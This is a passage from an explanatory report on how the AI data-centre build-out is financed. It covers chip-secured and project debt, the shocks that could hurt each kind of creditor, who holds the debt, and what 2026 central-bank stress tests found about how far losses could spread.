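| 2 years | $19.0 billion | $0.9 billion | $4.1 billion |
| 3 years | $13.0 billion | $1.9 billion | $3.3 billion |
| 4 years | $6.7 billion | $4.5 billion | $0.4 billion |

The junior lenders are owed $4.5 billion. If the racks lose 25% of their value a year, these lenders get all of it back after four years but only a fifth after two. If the racks lose 35% a year, the junior lenders get nothing in any of these years, and Broadcom has to cover the senior lenders' losses.

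Chipmakers often take on some of this risk. The US Federal Reserve's November 2026 financial stability report finds that makers of graphics chips frequently guarantee the resale value of chips used as collateral, according to *美联储重磅报告* (2026), an article by the Chinese financial news service Yicai. The guarantee makes lenders safer, but it carries the wrong-way risk described earlier.

A fall in chip rental prices can also lead to losses on data-centre buildings. A neocloud that has to rent out its chips for less when customer contracts expire still owes its landlord the same rent. Its shareholders and unsecured lenders would lose first, followed by the bondholders of any site where it stopped paying rent.

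### Which debts would each shock hurt?

| Shock | Hyperscaler's corporate bond | Project bond, investment-grade tenant | Project bond, weaker tenant with a backstop | Project bond, weaker tenant without a backstop | Debt secured on chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses cut AI spending | Repaid | Repaid, with some doubt about Oracle | Guarantor pays, within limits | Heavy losses, probably after years | Junior lenders lose; a guarantor protects the rest |
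| Shareholders stop funding the labs | Repaid | Repaid, with more doubt about Oracle | Guarantor pays, within limits | Losses if the tenant relied on the lab | Junior lenders lose if the lab defaults |
| Lenders refuse to refinance | Repaid if the company builds less | Repaid late, unless the debt amortises | Repaid late; the backstop doesn't apply | Repaid late, or a loss if the tenant is also weak | Little effect if the debt amortises |
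| A site is delayed | No direct loss | Possible loss before rent starts | Possible loss before the backstop starts | The same, with a tenant less able to help | Small losses if lenders pay out in stages |
| Chips lose value | Lower profits, but repaid | Little effect during the lease | Little effect during the lease | Losses if the tenant owns the chips and fails | Junior lenders lose if the lessee defaults |

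The table treats each shock separately, but the shocks would probably overlap. If businesses cut their AI spending, the labs' shareholders would lose confidence, lenders would be less willing to refinance, and used chips would fetch less. A bond with a backstop could survive the loss of its tenant and then default because nobody would refinance it.

A delay might partly offset the other shocks. If several sites opened late, there would be less compute to rent, and owners of finished buildings could find tenants more easily. An insurer holding bonds from twenty sites would benefit more than an investor holding bonds from only one.

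### How could creditors lose while the labs thrive?

Creditors who financed a particular site can be hurt even when the lab that wanted its compute is growing. If the site is late enough for the tenant to cancel, the lab can rent compute from another supplier, perhaps at a higher price, but the bondholders are left with a half-finished building.

Suppose a site has $1.1 billion of bonds, needs another $400 million to complete, and would then be worth $1.1 billion. Whoever provides the $400 million will want to be repaid first, which would leave the original bondholders with at most $700 million, or about 64 cents on the dollar.

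Short leases are another danger. When a lease ends, a lab may move to a newer building with cheaper power or room for newer chips, even if it is spending more on compute overall. Meta's guarantee protects Hyperion's lenders from much of this risk. At Lake Mariner, Fluidstack has agreed to stay for ten years but can decline both of its five-year extensions.

If that lease had six years left in 2030, a cautious new lender would want to be repaid before it ended. Repaying $3.2 billion over six years at 7.75% would take about $687 million a year, compared with $248 million for interest alone. If the rent couldn't cover those payments, the lender would have to rely on Fluidstack renewing the lease or another tenant taking the building, which would by then be ten years old.

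Better AI could also harm the same lenders through their other loans. Private credit means loans that funds and insurers make directly to companies rather than through bonds or banks. *Stress in global private credit markets and its implications for euro area* (Cera, Dieckelmann and colleagues, 2026), a European Central Bank (ECB) study, reports that investors have grown worried about private loans to software firms because AI might replace some of those firms' products. An insurer that has lent to both software firms and data centres could therefore lose money on its software loans because the labs were succeeding, and might then have less to lend to data centres.

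### Does less lending mean less compute?

A shortage of credit would eventually cause a shortage of compute. A lab with less compute can serve fewer customers or train weaker models, and either may reduce its revenue.

For example, at the third-quarter ratio of compute costs to revenue, a lab with a compute bill of $117 billion would have revenue of about $202 billion. If a tenth of the compute never arrived and revenue fell in proportion, the lab would save $11.7 billion but lose $20.2 billion of sales, leaving $8.5 billion less for staff and other costs. Shareholders and lenders would see slower growth and might offer less money for the next round of buildings.

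This is close to the worst case. A lab that is short of compute can raise its prices, or use chips for paying customers instead of training, which protects this year's revenue but risks a worse model next year. Scarcity also raises the rent on finished data centres, which makes lenders more willing to fund new ones. A credit shortage might therefore correct itself if demand stayed strong, but if demand was also falling, rents wouldn't rise and the shortage could last.

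#### Was credit limiting compute in 2026?

In August 2026, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute for the leading labs. Its main evidence was that Anthropic's suppliers and landlords had borrowed nearly $50 billion for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors had agreed to much of this debt before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026. Epoch AI expected later deals to be larger and cheaper if the first borrowers paid on time.

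Google or Broadcom provided some support for about 91% of the nearly $50 billion in financing. Only the $4.5 billion junior layer of the chip financing had none. It would therefore be risky to conclude from this lending that a neocloud without such a partner could also borrow.

In September and October, however, large junk-rated deals nearly stopped, and buyers were hard to find for some smaller ones. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk warns more than 200 AI cloud companies face 'guppy-level death'*, reports that Musk expected many neoclouds to fail or merge as a result. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, said AI borrowers were competing with governments for the same money, causing a "shortage of capital".

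However, lenders were still financing some weak borrowers. CoreWeave took on another $4.2 billion of debt in September. It told Osmonbekov that lenders distinguish between companies building speculative capacity and those with contracts and creditworthy customers. The banks behind Anthropic's $63 billion chip financing also stayed in the deal, though they got better terms.

Brill wrote at the end of November that the pace of AI building depends partly on whether investors keep buying new bonds. They were still willing to lend, but they increasingly wanted faster repayment, finished buildings, stronger leases and more collateral. Brill was keeping money in reserve because he expected bonds to become cheaper. That is sensible for one investor, but if many did the same, borrowers would have to pay more or wait.

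Epoch AI and Brill could both be right, because Epoch AI were writing about the leading labs in the near term, and credit takes a long time to affect compute. Digital Drive's developer, for example, sold bonds in September 2026 and planned to open in March 2028. If a developer couldn't borrow that autumn, the gap in new computing capacity would appear in about 2028. In the meantime, thousands of megawatts that earlier bonds had paid for would still open. Labs could therefore keep growing through 2027 even if credit was scarce.

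#### Which plans did companies cut or delay?

Most of the changes companies made in 2026 had more than one cause. Oracle and OpenAI dropped the Abilene expansion partly because of financing, but Microsoft soon took it on. Anthropic took the first Monarch building after Microsoft and Google had decided against the campus. In the autumn, QTS borrowed much less than it sought and CoreWeave declined to sell unsecured bonds, while the concern at Oracle's New Mexico site was a possible construction delay.

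None of these is a clear case of a developer abandoning a data centre because nobody would lend. Lenders had raised borrowing costs and refused some loans, but the effect on compute was still small or had yet to appear. OpenAI's target for compute spending rose between February and July.

### Who holds the debt?

It matters who holds the debt because some holders can't wait for a late repayment, and because losses could spread to people who didn't choose to lend to data centres.

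Insurers and pension funds are the lenders that can wait longest for repayment. Slok (2026), a paper for an ECB conference, argues that they are better suited than banks to financing long-lived assets, because bank depositors can withdraw their money overnight, while a pension fund may have obligations it doesn't need to pay for 20 years. The argument is fairly strong for loans on finished buildings but weaker for loans on chips that may be obsolete in five years. Slok's employer, Apollo, has an interest in the argument because funds it manages led the lending for Anthropic's first leased chips.

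Vamvakidis and Wu warn that insurers and pension funds, though patient investors, have bought more assets that are hard to sell and increasingly rely on the same asset managers. If several needed cash at the same time, they might all try to sell the same assets.

**Private-credit funds** vary more. A traditional fund keeps its investors' money until it closes, so nobody can force it to sell a loan early. Some newer funds let investors withdraw at regular intervals, but their loans may take years to mature. The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks* reports that Blue Owl, Ares, Apollo, Blackstone and KKR limited withdrawals in 2026. Several of these firms lend to or own data centres, but investors were worried mainly about credit quality in general.

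A limit on withdrawals protects the fund from having to sell loans at a bad price. It may also discourage people from investing, which would leave the fund with less to lend to the next data centre.

Banks lend both to developers and to the funds. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to companies involved in financing advanced computing, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). That figure overstates the banks' exposure to AI because it includes large technology firms and utilities that could repay their loans without payments from the labs. But it also includes developers, SPVs and private-credit vehicles, where losses would be more likely.

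**Bond funds** hold many of the most frequently traded bonds. Their investors can usually withdraw quickly, so a fund may have to sell when there are few buyers. Its investors would then take a permanent loss on bonds that might have been repaid in full.

### How far could the losses spread?

Central banks became more concerned about AI debt during 2026. In November 2025, the ECB warned mainly that share prices could fall abruptly if AI companies' earnings disappointed (Channels TV, *ECB Warns Of Stretched AI Valuations, Sovereign Debt Risks*). In January, *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, predicted that companies would rely less on their own cash and more on debt, but considered the risk to financial stability moderate. In April, the IMF described the likely effect of an AI slowdown as modest.

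Yicai reports the Fed's estimate that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Such debt had risen from less than 6% of investment-grade borrowing by non-financial companies to about 31%. About $1.1 trillion of publicly traded debt was outstanding, not counting private loans.

Seven companies have promised far more than they have borrowed. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes $3 trillion of leases, contracts and guarantees that do not appear as debt on their balance sheets. Adding their $800 billion of ordinary debt brings the total to $3.8 trillion. This is close to the $4 trillion that *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives for the hyperscalers, although the two groups of companies may differ.

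Most of that money would buy things the companies intend to use, so it shouldn't be counted as expected losses. But a hyperscaler that must already pay for its own orders may be less willing to rescue a failed developer or take over the developer's building.

#### What the stress tests found

No single test covers all five shocks, but two give a sense of scale. In the IMF's October 2026 test, which Vamvakidis and Wu summarise, banks holding 22% of global banking assets would end an adverse scenario with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier. The banking system as a whole remained resilient. The result suggests that more banks would be poorly placed to absorb losses on AI debt, although the test covers banks broadly and does not estimate those losses.

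The ECB's test, by Cera and colleagues, is closer to the subject. It assumed a severe shock to private credit in which 10% of ordinary loans defaulted and lenders lost half of each defaulted loan. For loans to software firms, it assumed that 30% defaulted and lenders lost 80% of each. It also assumed a 30% fall in share prices and a 25% fall in the value of junk bonds.

Euro-area banks would lose no more than 1.3% of their equity. They have lent only about €62.5 billion to private-credit funds, and their claims are mostly senior. Insurers hold about €211 billion in private credit, or 2.3% of their assets, and pension funds hold €52 billion, or 1.4%.

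Pension funds could nevertheless lose 5% to 6% of their total assets, according to Asia Business Daily. Direct losses on private loans would be only about 0.3% of the funds' assets (1.4% × 30% × 80%), even if all of those loans had gone to software firms. The rest would come from other investments, mainly shares, that fell in value as the shock spread.

The same may be true of data-centre debt. Junk-rated and unrated AI infrastructure companies had raised about $107 billion by May 2026. At the ECB's harsh loss rates for software loans, their lenders would lose about $26 billion. That would be very painful for the funds involved, but WorldCom alone defaulted on about $30 billion in 2002. For a wider crisis, investors would probably have to sell much more than the defaulted debt.

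A partial test came in November, when companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion of market value in a week before prices partly recovered, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Some hedge funds made the fall worse by reducing their borrowing, but the Bank of England found little effect on other markets. It warned that in a more severe shock, investors with losses on shares might also have to sell government bonds.

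The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) similarly concludes that banks have no material direct exposure to a fall in AI assets, but could lose money through their links with funds and insurers. Vamvakidis and Wu point out, for example, that direct-lending funds have made many promises to lend on demand, which borrowers would use when other money was scarce. The funds might then need cash from their own banks. The IMF economists want regulators to make banks hold more capital against loans to AI companies and private credit, and to limit how much they lend to either.
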